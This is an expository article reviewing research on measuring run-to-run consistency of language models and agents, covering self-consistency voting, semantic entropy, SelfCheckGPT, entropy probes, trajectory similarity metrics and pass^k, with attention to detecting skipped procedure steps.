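The coefficient of variation makes sense only for quantities with a true zero, such as weight or money. A forecast of 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C has a coefficient of 10%. The same forecast in Fahrenheit is 68 °F with a standard deviation of 3.6 °F, which gives a coefficient of about 5%.

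The tester can also count two numbers as the same if they lead to the same action, such as the same insulin dose after rounding, and then use the agreement share and entropy. However, with rounding, estimates of 54 g and 56 g can count as a disagreement because a boundary falls between them, while 56 g and 64 g count as a match.

### How voting became a measure of confidence

Self-consistency began as a way to get better answers, and its use as a warning sign was a by-product. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, described the method, which works like this:

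1. Give the model a question, preceded by a few worked examples that reason step by step. For arithmetic, they wrote eight.
2. Sample many responses, each with its own chain of reasoning. Their main experiments used 40.
3. Set the reasoning aside, keep the final answers and take the most common one.

In one of their questions, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. Google's PaLM-540B answered 40 when it wrote its single most likely response. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

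Voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The model is old, and much of what it got wrong is now easy for newer models, but the reasoning behind the method hasn't changed. Wang, Wei and colleagues assumed that correct chains of reasoning, however varied, tend to reach the same answer, while faulty chains tend to reach different ones.

Voting depends heavily on the assumption that errors are spread across different wrong answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of runs. If its errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers, then in 40 runs the right answer would get about 16 votes and each wrong one about four, so the vote is nearly always right. If all the errors land on one wrong answer, that answer gets about 24 votes and usually wins, which makes voting less accurate than a single run.

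Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that response. With an adjustment for length, this gave 74.1% on GSM8K, about the same as plain counting, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions. So a tester who can't see token probabilities loses little by just counting votes.

On GSM8K, the share of the 40 chains that agreed with the winning answer was strongly correlated with accuracy. Low agreement could therefore be used to flag answers that were probably wrong, without needing an answer key.

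But this finding about correctness doesn't apply directly to whether a model followed a procedure. Self-consistency benefits when runs use different methods, whereas a procedure is meant to make every run use the same one. If Henry's question had come with an instruction to locate both stops and subtract, the chain that subtracted both distances from 60 would have broken that instruction without lowering the agreement share.

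In another experiment, they replaced the numbers in the worked examples' reasoning with random ones but kept the final answers, so the examples contained lines such as "7 + 6 = 5". Without voting, this lowered the accuracy of LaMDA-137B, another Google model, from 17.1% to 14.9%, but with 40 votes its accuracy reached 23.4%. Because voting improved accuracy even when the steps in the examples made no sense, a higher score after voting is poor evidence that a model has followed the steps it was shown.

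### Grading with a written rubric

Rubric grading is a better test case because the model receives explicit criteria. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight models three times on the same grading tasks, with identical prompts and a temperature of 0.6. In one task, the model marked a summary of a news article 0 if it was consistent with the article or 1 if it wasn't. The prompt listed five kinds of inconsistency to check for: invented information, contradictions, wrong names or places, omissions and timing errors. In another task, the model chose the better of two chatbot conversations or declared a tie.

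The table shows each model's agreement with itself, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. A common threshold for good agreement is 0.8.

| Model | Checking summaries | Comparing conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Increasing the number of runs up to ten did not significantly change α.

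There is a good case that these figures reflect a vague rubric rather than models ignoring it. Every summary omits something, and the prompt didn't explain how important a missing point had to be. Another task asked the models to read a text, look for problems and score qualities such as coherence and fluency from 1 to 5, but the instructions didn't define the difference between a 3 and a 4. All three models had low agreement on fluency, although chance correction may have contributed, since α can be low when nearly every text gets the same mark. Human experts had trouble with these scales too. The α between experts was 0.80 for factual consistency but only 0.40 for relevance, though nobody measured whether each expert would have given the same marks twice.

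All three models received the same prompt about summaries, but their α values ranged from 0.33 to 0.79, so something about the models must matter as well as vagueness. Qwen3-32B may have applied the criteria more carefully, or it may just have consistently applied one interpretation of them, which would raise α even if the rubric's author intended a different one.

Haldar and Hockenmaier also told the models to think step by step before grading summaries. If Llama's grades had varied because it answered without first working through the criteria, this should have made them more consistent, but its α went from 0.33 to 0.32. This is only weak evidence against the idea that Llama skipped the work for lack of room to reason, because a general request to think doesn't require a model to check all five kinds of error in turn. The two other models write out their reasoning by default, but the study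 didn't compare that reasoning with the rubric, so it establishes that the grades were unreliable but not whether the models followed the criteria. Haldar and Hockenmaier also ask whether the task was well defined.

Lowering the temperature can make runs agree without making the grading more accurate. In the paper's last comparison, a single sampled run of Qwen3-32B matched the human verdicts on summaries 79.4% of the time on average, giving equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries. Turning sampling off made every run identical and gave 79.2%, while a majority vote over three sampled runs gave 80.6%.

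### Semantic entropy

When the answers are whole sentences, counting only exact matches as agreement overstates the disagreement. Suppose a shop's AI assistant applies a returns policy to a kettle returned late, and ten runs produce ten differently worded replies. Six refuse a refund, three offer store credit and one offers a full refund. If the tester compares the exact text, all ten replies count as different and the entropy is 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten runs.

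Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, measured the spread of meanings instead:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Take two answers and ask a language model whether the first *entails* the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Then ask the same in the other direction. The question itself is part of the comparison, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" can match.
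3. If each entails the other, put them in the same group. In practice, the program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. If the probabilities aren't available, use the share of answers in each group.
5. Calculate H = −Σ p ln p over the groups.

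In the kettle example, the groups contain 6, 3 and 1 answers, so H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90 nats. If all ten replies had refused the refund, even in different words, they would have formed one group and H would have been 0.

Farquhar and colleagues found that counting worked about as well as using the probabilities, so the method can be used with models that return only text. Grouping the answers adds to the cost. Ten answers take 9 comparisons, or 18 entailment questions, if they all mean the same thing, and 45 comparisons, or 90 questions, if they all differ. A small model can answer these questions, so each one usually costs much less than a run.

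The study covered six open-weight models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all now superseded, and five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and maths word problems. For each of the 30 combinations of model and question set, it tested whether semantic entropy could predict wrong answers on 400 questions. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. A detector that scores answers at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

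Semantic entropy scored 0.790 on average. Ordinary entropy, which does not account for different sentences having the same meaning, averaged 0.691. A classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.687, and a method that showed the model its own sampled answers and asked whether the main one was true scored 0.698.

Farquhar and colleagues limited their claims to *confabulations*, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random draw would have produced a different answer. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They did not intend the method for systematic errors, which a model makes because it learned a common misconception or reasons badly in the same way each time. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes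 consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy.

The 0.790 from the *Nature* study measures how well entropy predicts wrong answers, not how well it detects skipped procedures. The models had no procedure to follow, and the researchers withheld the reference passages that came with some of the questions, to make mistakes more common. The scoring would also be wrong for measuring adherence. If a model guessed and its samples scattered, but its main answer happened to be right, the study counted the high entropy as a false alarm, even though it would have correctly signaled that the model hadn't done the work.

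### How grouping goes wrong

Semantic entropy is reliable only if the answers are grouped correctly, and the strict two-way test can separate answers that a person would treat as the same. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some runs produced "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers went into different groups and the method wrongly flagged a confabulation.

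For a different experiment, they relaxed the rule to count two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This fixes the BSkyB case but can make the result depend on the order of the answers. For example, "1998" is compatible with both "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998", which contradict each other. If "1998" comes first, both dates can join its group and the entropy is 0. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "5 March 1998" starts a new group, "1998" joins the first one, and the entropy is 0.64.

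The problem is worse for long answers. Two replies that share nine of their ten claims don't entail each other, so the strict test treats them the same as two replies with nothing in common. Ten long replies that mostly agree could easily end up in ten separate groups.

The model that judges entailment also makes mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its decisions agreed well with those of human raters, but they used the much smaller DeBERTa for very short answers, where it worked better. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had retired. It also measured how often each grouping method agreed with human annotators on whether two answers matched. A tester could usefully do the same by marking by hand whether each of 50 pairs of answers from the real task matches,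 then checking how often the software agrees.

Some researchers skip the entailment questions and compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that similar texts have similar numbers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups short answers this way. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) does so for answers in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and counts two answers as the same if their similarity is above 0.75. This is faster, but as *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size* points out, similar meaning is not equal meaning. "Approve the refund" and "Do not approve the refund" are on the same subject and share most of their words, so a similarity score could well group them together. For a procedure, that would be a serious error, because opposite decisions would count as agreement.

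Even when answers are grouped perfectly by meaning, small samples still bias the estimate. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of these methods, notes that common approximations underestimate semantic entropy, and that this can be corrected by estimating how many distinct meanings the model could produce, including those that haven't appeared in the sample.

The simplest solution, when the task allows it, is to avoid free text. The shop could ask for a last line containing only "refund", "credit" or "refuse", so the tester can count labels. The label should come after the reasoning, unlike the estimates in Street's carbohydrate study.

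### Checking long answers piece by piece

Some outputs, such as reports, can't be reduced to a label, but they can be compared part by part. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, generated a main answer at temperature 0 and 20 more at temperature 1, then compared every sentence of the main answer with each of the 20. In one version, a language model decides whether each extra answer supports the sentence. "Yes" scores 0 and "no" scores 1, and the sentence's score is the average. If 14 of the 20 answers don't support a sentence, it scores 0.7.

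SelfCheckGPT tests five ways of comparing a main answer with 20 others, and these can treat missing information differently. If the main answer mentions a person's degree and the other 20 don't, the version that asks whether each answer supports the sentence counts all 20 against it. The version that looks for contradictions is meant to penalise only answers that conflict with the sentence. Either could be right for a written procedure, because a required warning that appears in one run and is missing from 20 others is a serious disagreement, while a missing optional remark is not.

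SelfCheckGPT was tested on 238 Wikipedia-style articles that GPT-3 wrote about people. Human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly inaccurate. SelfCheckGPT found the inaccurate sentences better than methods that used the model's own token probabilities. Like semantic entropy, it targets false statements rather than skipped instructions. But it scores each sentence, so it shows where the runs differ, which a single entropy figure for the whole text can't do.

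Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to long text in a similar way, using biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people. They first tried resampling each sentence, but the new sentences often covered a different subject, such as the person's family instead of their job. That made the runs look inconsistent when only the order of the facts had changed. So they split each biography into separate claims, had a model write six questions per claim that the claim might answer, and collected three new answers to each question. The method beat both simpler checks they tried, but it required 2,700 extra answers for 150 claims.

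Refusals needed an exception. GPT-4 often replied that the information wasn't available, and a set of matching refusals would have had an entropy of 0, as if the model were certain of the fact. When more than half of the answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not provided", the program recorded the highest possible uncertainty instead. Measuring agreement in a procedure calls for a similar check, because ten identical refusals show only that the model reliably declines the task.

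### How the detectors compare

The studies that introduced these methods used different models and questions, so their scores are hard to compare. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors of *hallucinations*, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported. It tested them under the same conditions, on 17 datasets and four models from the Llama and Qwen families. Methods that needed repeated runs all used the same five samples. GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers as correct or incorrect.

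The table gives the AUROC of six detectors for two of the models. Word overlap measures how many words the sampled answers share. Perplexity measures how improbable the words of an answer are under the model that wrote it, and it needs only one run. Semantic entropy probes, described below, also need only one run.

| Detector | Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Questions, Qwen3-14B | Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | Maths, Qwen3-14B |
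|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Word overlap | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction version) | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.58 |

Semantic entropy did much worse here than in the *Nature* study, and on maths with Llama-3.1-8B it was no better than chance. Using five samples instead of ten may explain some of the drop. Another plausible reason is that the maths answers contained long chains of reasoning, which rarely entail each other even when they reach the same result. Word overlap, a far cruder measure, did better on maths for both models. For problems with numerical answers, a tester would do better to extract the final number from each response and count how often each number appears.

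No method was best in every case. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.81 on maths with one model and 0.61 with the other, so a detector's performance on one model is a weak guide to its performance on another. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested four very small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.638, but semantic entropy tended to give correct answers more suspicious scores than wrong ones. Before relying on one of these detectors, testers should try it on some cases with known outcomes, at least to check that a high score indicates a likely error.

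In the dataset closest to following instructions, models had to choose the right tool and fill in its settings. The version of SelfCheckGPT that measures similarity scored 0.79 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.70 for Qwen3-14B, while the models' stated confidence scored 0.54 and 0.59. This fits Street's finding that a model's stated confidence was nearly useless. However, the labels recorded only whether the tool call was right, not how the model arrived at it.

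Perplexity did better than either on the same tool-use task, at 0.83 and 0.80, without repeated runs. Li and colleagues point out that sampling often takes more computation than any other part of detection, and that the extra computation doesn't always improve results. If a provider reveals token probabilities, a tester looking for wrong answers should probably check perplexity before doing ten runs. The benchmark didn't test whether perplexity also reveals a skipped procedure. It might not, because a well-practised shortcut could produce an answer to which the model assigns a high probability.

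### Estimating the spread from a single run

If a model's internal state already reflects how much its answers would vary, there may be no need to sample them. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict semantic entropy from the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes a text. For each training question, they did the following:

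1. They generated one answer and saved the model's internal state at a chosen point.
2. They sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and calculated the semantic entropy.
3. They labelled the question "high" or "low" according to that entropy.
4. They trained the probe to predict the label from the saved state.

After training, the probe needs only one run. Its training labels come from disagreement among the model's own answers, so no answer key is required. Across several models and question sets, the probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. They worked almost as well on the model's state just before it began to answer, so a system could flag a doubtful question without generating any text.

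Kossen and colleagues tested whether a probe was detecting real uncertainty by giving Llama-2-7B trivia questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. With the passage, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data included no questions with passages.

One of the high scores, on the biology questions, could come from the probe just recognising yes-or-no questions. The set included many of them, and their answers have low entropy anyway because so few answers are possible. The same problem applies to procedures. A probe trained on a mixture of tasks might learn only which tasks have few possible outputs, and nothing about how the model handled them.

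The probes predicted wrong answers on new kinds of questions better than classifiers trained directly on correctness, by 7.7 AUROC points for Llama-2-7B and 10.5 for Mistral-7B, but they didn't match full sampling. In *OpenHalDet*, the probe scored well above semantic entropy on Llama-3.1-8B, which is odd because it was trained to imitate semantic entropy. Perhaps training on many questions smooths out some of the noise in a five-sample estimate. But the probe did slightly worse than semantic entropy on maths with Qwen3-14B, so its advantage isn't reliable.

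Datta and colleagues also found that detectors with access to a model's internals did better than SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy in all five languages they tested. But their detector needed labelled examples of right and wrong answers, and it performed poorly when they trained it in English and tested it in another language.

All these methods require access to the model's internal state, so they can't be used on commercial models available only through a provider's service. With an open-weight model, the tester still has to sample ten answers for each training question, so a probe saves money only if the same model will handle many similar tasks.

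## Comparing the steps that agents take across runs

The log of an agent's tool calls, its trajectory, is usually better evidence of whether it followed a procedure than its final answer, which leaves out most of what it did. In the earlier example, a shop requires an eligibility check before any refund. If one run made the check and another skipped it, both would refund an eligible customer, and only the logs would show the difference.

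Comparing runs can reveal a step that the agent takes in only some of them. If every run skips a step, the logs will match on that step, so the tester has to compare a log with the procedure to find the omission.

Agents sometimes skip steps in ways that a correct result can hide. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) manually reviewed 900 trajectories from three models (Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1). Some agents guessed the structure of a database instead of inspecting it. Another task required particular lines from a long text file, and the main difficulty was opening the file at those lines rather than estimating their contents. The benchmark graded only outcomes, so a lucky guess would have passed. The file names and data changed with each attempt, so the study does not measure run-to-run variance.

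Logs also don't show everything an agent does. If the policy allows refunds within 30 days and the agent compares the dates without using a tool, no tool call records the comparison. And a call to an eligibility tool doesn't prove that the agent used the result.

### Four ways to compare trajectories

The simplest measure is the number of *unique action sequences* in a set of runs. If eight runs go search-read-email and two go search-email, the set has two unique sequences. The *first point of divergence* is the earliest step at which the runs differ, which is step 2 in this example.

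*Tool-sequence similarity* measures how far apart two sequences are. It uses the *edit distance*, the smallest number of steps that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other:

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer sequence

Deleting "read" turns search-read-email into search-email, so the edit distance is 1. The longer sequence has three steps, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. For more than two runs, the tester averages the similarity over every pair. The ten runs above make 45 pairs, of which 29 match exactly and 16 score 0.67, for an average of 0.88.

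The same omission lowers the score less in a longer procedure. If one run takes 20 steps and another leaves out one of them, the two runs score 0.95, even if the missing step was the only safety check.

*Argument consistency* compares the arguments the agent gives to each tool, such as a search term or an email address. The score for each pair of calls is the number of arguments they share divided by the number of distinct arguments across both. If two runs email the same person with differently worded messages, they share one argument (the address) out of three (the address and two messages), so they score 0.33.

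This measure matches calls by position, so a missing step can distort it. If one run searches, reads and then emails, and another makes the same search and sends the same email but skips the read, the searches score 1, but the first run's read is compared with the second run's email and scores 0. The average is 0.5, even though the runs differ only in the read.

### Question-answering agents

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested whether differences between runs predict wrong answers. Four models, acting as agents, each answered 200 questions from HotpotQA ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which are mixed in with eight irrelevant ones. The agents had tools for searching titles, retrieving a text and submitting an answer.

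| Model | Accuracy | Average unique sequences | Accuracy with 1–2 sequences | Accuracy with 4 or more | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |

Every model was more accurate on questions where its runs took one or two different sequences of steps than on questions where they took four or more. The AUROC column shows how well the best measure for each model predicted whether the model's most common answer was wrong. The number of sequences was the best measure only for Gemini. For the other three models, the best measure was the entropy of the final answers, which can be calculated without trajectories. Mehta picked the best measure for each model using the same results that the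 scores are based on, which probably makes the scores a little too high.

Llama's runs had split by step 2 on half of the questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. But agreement between runs at step 2 was a poor predictor of whether the majority answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60, close to chance.

Disagreement between runs still did better than the model's stated confidence. On 100 questions with five runs each, disagreement scored 0.65 for Claude, 0.73 for GPT-5 and 0.74 for Llama, while stated confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Combining the two gave no improvement.

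Mehta then compared taking a majority vote across three runs, as in self-consistency, with answering only when all three runs gave the same answer.

| Model | One run | Majority of three | Only when all three agree | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
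| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added at most 2 points, but filtering added 6 to 14 points for every model except Gemini. Mehta attributes this to early wrong searches, which commit an agent to the wrong route, so its runs repeat the same error and a vote can't correct it. But the comparison favours the filter because its accuracy covers only the questions it answered, and someone still has to handle the four in ten or so that it left unanswered.

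Gemini gained only 1.2 points from the filter, which compares only answers. It may often have reached the same wrong answer by different routes. This is more likely than Mehta's explanation, that Gemini took a consistent route to a wrong answer on some questions, because such questions made up 9% of the total for both Gemini and GPT-5, and GPT-5 gained 8.5 points. On the 122 questions where Gemini's ten runs took one or two routes, it was 86.5% accurate. Keeping only those questions would have covered 61% of the total with far better accuracy than filtering by answer, though it would have needed ten runs instead of three. This is the study's best evidence that trajectories can reveal something that answers don't.

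Gemini's variation also depended on the top-p setting. At first, more than 99% of its runs were identical, even at a temperature of 0.7. They began to vary only after Mehta set top-p to 0.95. A tester who missed this would have concluded that Gemini was almost perfectly consistent.

Much of the link between variation and errors comes from difficulty, because hard questions lead to both more searching and more mistakes. Mehta measured each question's difficulty by the average accuracy of all four models. After controlling for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. The number of sequences therefore explained about a quarter of the remaining variation in accuracy for Gemini, 3% for GPT-5 and Llama, and almost none for Claude.

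Mehta argues that Claude was right so consistently that there was little variation to explain. Controlling for difficulty may also be too strict, because each model's own accuracy makes up a quarter of the difficulty measure, so the control removes some of what the sequences were supposed to predict. Still, a tester using Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no evidence from this study that counting sequences adds anything to knowing which questions are hard.

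Questions that took more steps on average also had more unique sequences, with a correlation between 0.50 and 0.74 for each of the four models. This is partly because every extra step is another chance to vary, so the number of unique sequences can't be compared between a short procedure and a long one.

The same four models also attempted 50 software repairs, five times each. Claude's number of steps varied least from run to run, followed by GPT-5, Gemini and Llama, the same order as on HotpotQA. This suggests that consistency is partly a trait of the model, which is one reason to run the control task on the same model. However, two orderings of four models would match by chance one time in 24.

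Mehta's accuracy results all measure whether the agents' answers were correct. The agents could choose how to reach an answer, so taking different steps did not violate any procedure.

### Agents with more tools

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested agents in a setting closer to office work, with ten simulated tools, including ones for contacts, email, a calendar, product searches and calculations. One of the 19 tasks was to find Alice's email address and tell her that a meeting had moved to 3 pm. Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B) did each task ten times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences between runs came from the models.

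Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, but often with different arguments. Their final messages were word-for-word identical less than 5% of the time. Llama had the lowest tool-sequence similarity, 0.71, while the other five models scored between 0.87 and 0.92.

Only the similarity of tool sequences across runs predicted success. When a model's runs on a task had a similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2% of them succeeded, compared with 61.2% when similarity was lower. Argument consistency did not correlate significantly with success. Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless and that tool-sequence similarity can indicate reliability without an answer key.

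The scoring method accounts for some of this result. Yagubyan counted a run as correct only if it called every required tool, its key arguments matched expected patterns and its reply contained the expected information. Suppose a task requires looking up Alice's address and then emailing her, and five of ten runs skip the lookup. Those five fail even if they guess her address correctly. Skipping the lookup also lowers the average similarity between runs to 0.72, so the success rate and similarity correlate whether or not the omission affected the email.

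But the scoring did not guarantee the correlation. Ten runs that all skipped the lookup would have had a similarity of 1 and a success rate of 0, and an unnecessary extra search in some runs would have lowered similarity without lowering the success rate. The correlation appeared because failures were more common where the sequences varied. That is mildly encouraging for the repeated-runs test, because it suggests that these models tended to miss required tools in some runs rather than in all of them. However, the comparison does not control for difficulty, which accounted for much of the link in Mehta's study.

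The scoring also makes variation in arguments look harmless. A pattern that accepts any message containing "3pm" ignores differences in wording, but argument consistency counts all of them. The simulated contact lookup treated "Alice" and "alice" as the same. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) counts a call as correct only if both the tool and its arguments are right, because one bad value can spoil every later step that depends on it.

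Yagubyan's study comes closer than most to testing adherence, because it partly scores agents on which steps they took. For one task, the request listed the steps (find an email, look up the sender, schedule a meeting), and the scoring required them in that order. But most tasks gave a goal without a method, and the general instructions told the agents to call tools only when necessary. The paper also combines its three criteria into a single pass-or-fail score. A separate score for required tools would have shown how well variation predicts a skipped step.

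An agent can also vary in whether it reads the procedure. *Skill Roulette* (2026) uses repeated trials to measure how often coding agents open a *skill*, which is a set of written instructions that the agent can choose to load. According to the paper, Yagubyan's results don't establish how repeatable this choice is. A tester should therefore count opening the instructions as a step and look for it in the log.

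### How vague requests increase variance

Four of Yagubyan's tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." Argument consistency averaged 0.52 on these and 0.72 on the others. Tool-sequence similarity differed less, at 0.79 and 0.89. Different runs of the meetings task can all be reasonable, since an agent could list the meetings, search for related emails or look up the attendees.

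Yagubyan advises developers to clarify a task before switching models, because ambiguity affected argument consistency more than the choice of model did. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only four tasks were ambiguous, and the choice of model significantly affected tool order. On the ambiguous tasks, Llama's tool-sequence similarity was 0.54, while every commercial model scored above 0.80.

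Vague wording in a procedure makes runs vary more even when the model follows it. Given the instruction "Make sure the customer is entitled to a refund", one run might check the date of purchase and another the customer's account, without either skipping the step. "Call the eligibility tool before the refund tool" allows much less variation, so a difference between runs is stronger evidence that the model isn't following the procedure.

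Yagubyan also found that 60% of first divergences happened in the first two steps, and suggests comparing only the first two tool calls with a reference run. But the tasks were short, averaging 1.9 calls for the easy ones and 3.0 for the hard ones, so runs had few later steps at which to diverge. In a longer procedure, this check would miss an agent that followed every step until it skipped the final confirmation.

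### The chance that every run succeeds

A shop that handles thousands of refunds needs to know how reliably its agent gets the same case right. *Pass^k* measures this as the probability that k runs of a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds with probability 0.8 and the runs are independent, pass^5 is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. For the same agent, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 0.999.

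For a whole benchmark, the tester averages pass^k across tasks. An agent that solves each task 80% of the time has a pass^5 of 0.33, while one that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^5 of 0.80. Both have the same ordinary accuracy, but repeated runs would expose only the first agent's errors, because the second fails in the same way every time.

Pass^k became well known through τ-bench, a 2024 customer service simulation in which agents talk to a simulated user and change records in a database. According to Mehta, GPT-4o succeeded in 60% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was 25%. If it had succeeded 60% of the time on every task, its pass^8 would have been under 2%, so it must have handled some tasks reliably and others badly.

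Models newer than GPT-4o still show a large gap between solving a task once and solving it every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, running each task 20 times. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but only 17.6% in all 20 runs (its pass^20). GPT-6 Astra had a pass^20 of 46.9% and an ordinary accuracy of 58.3%, so it must have failed repeatedly on many of the tasks it didn't solve every time. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%.

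These figures measure correctness, so an agent can have a high pass^k and still skip the eligibility check in every run. The same calculation works for adherence if the tester defines success as completing every required step. An agent that completes them all in 95% of runs has a 36% chance of doing so in all 20 of 20 runs.

### Consistency of outcomes, actions and cost

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured both outcomes, which tool-sequence similarity leaves out, and trajectories, which pass^k leaves out. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on every task, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files, and from the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that remained after other researchers found errors in 24 of the original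 50.

They used four measures of consistency, each from 0 to 1:

- *Outcome consistency* is (2p − 1)² for a task, where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do.
- *Action-type consistency* compares how often each kind of action occurs in two runs and ignores the order. It is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions.
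- *Action-order consistency* is tool-sequence similarity under another name.
- *Resource consistency* falls as cost, time and the number of calls vary more between runs. If c is their average coefficient of variation, the score is e^(−c).

An earlier version of the outcome formula gave 0 to every task whose runs were not unanimous, because it estimated the variance by dividing by one less than the number of runs. For these tasks, which had pass-or-fail results, that estimate always exceeded the maximum the formula allowed. Outcome scores from the preprint are therefore too low.

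The team's results site, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, uses the corrected formula. The table combines the site's GAIA results with its τ-bench pages for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcomes | Action types | Action order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
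| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

GPT-5.5 was 19 points more accurate than GPT-5.2 on τ-bench but only slightly more consistent. On GAIA, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than its predecessor on overall reliability, which combines consistency with other qualities. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways. If so, a capable model's trajectories vary partly because it has several good methods available.

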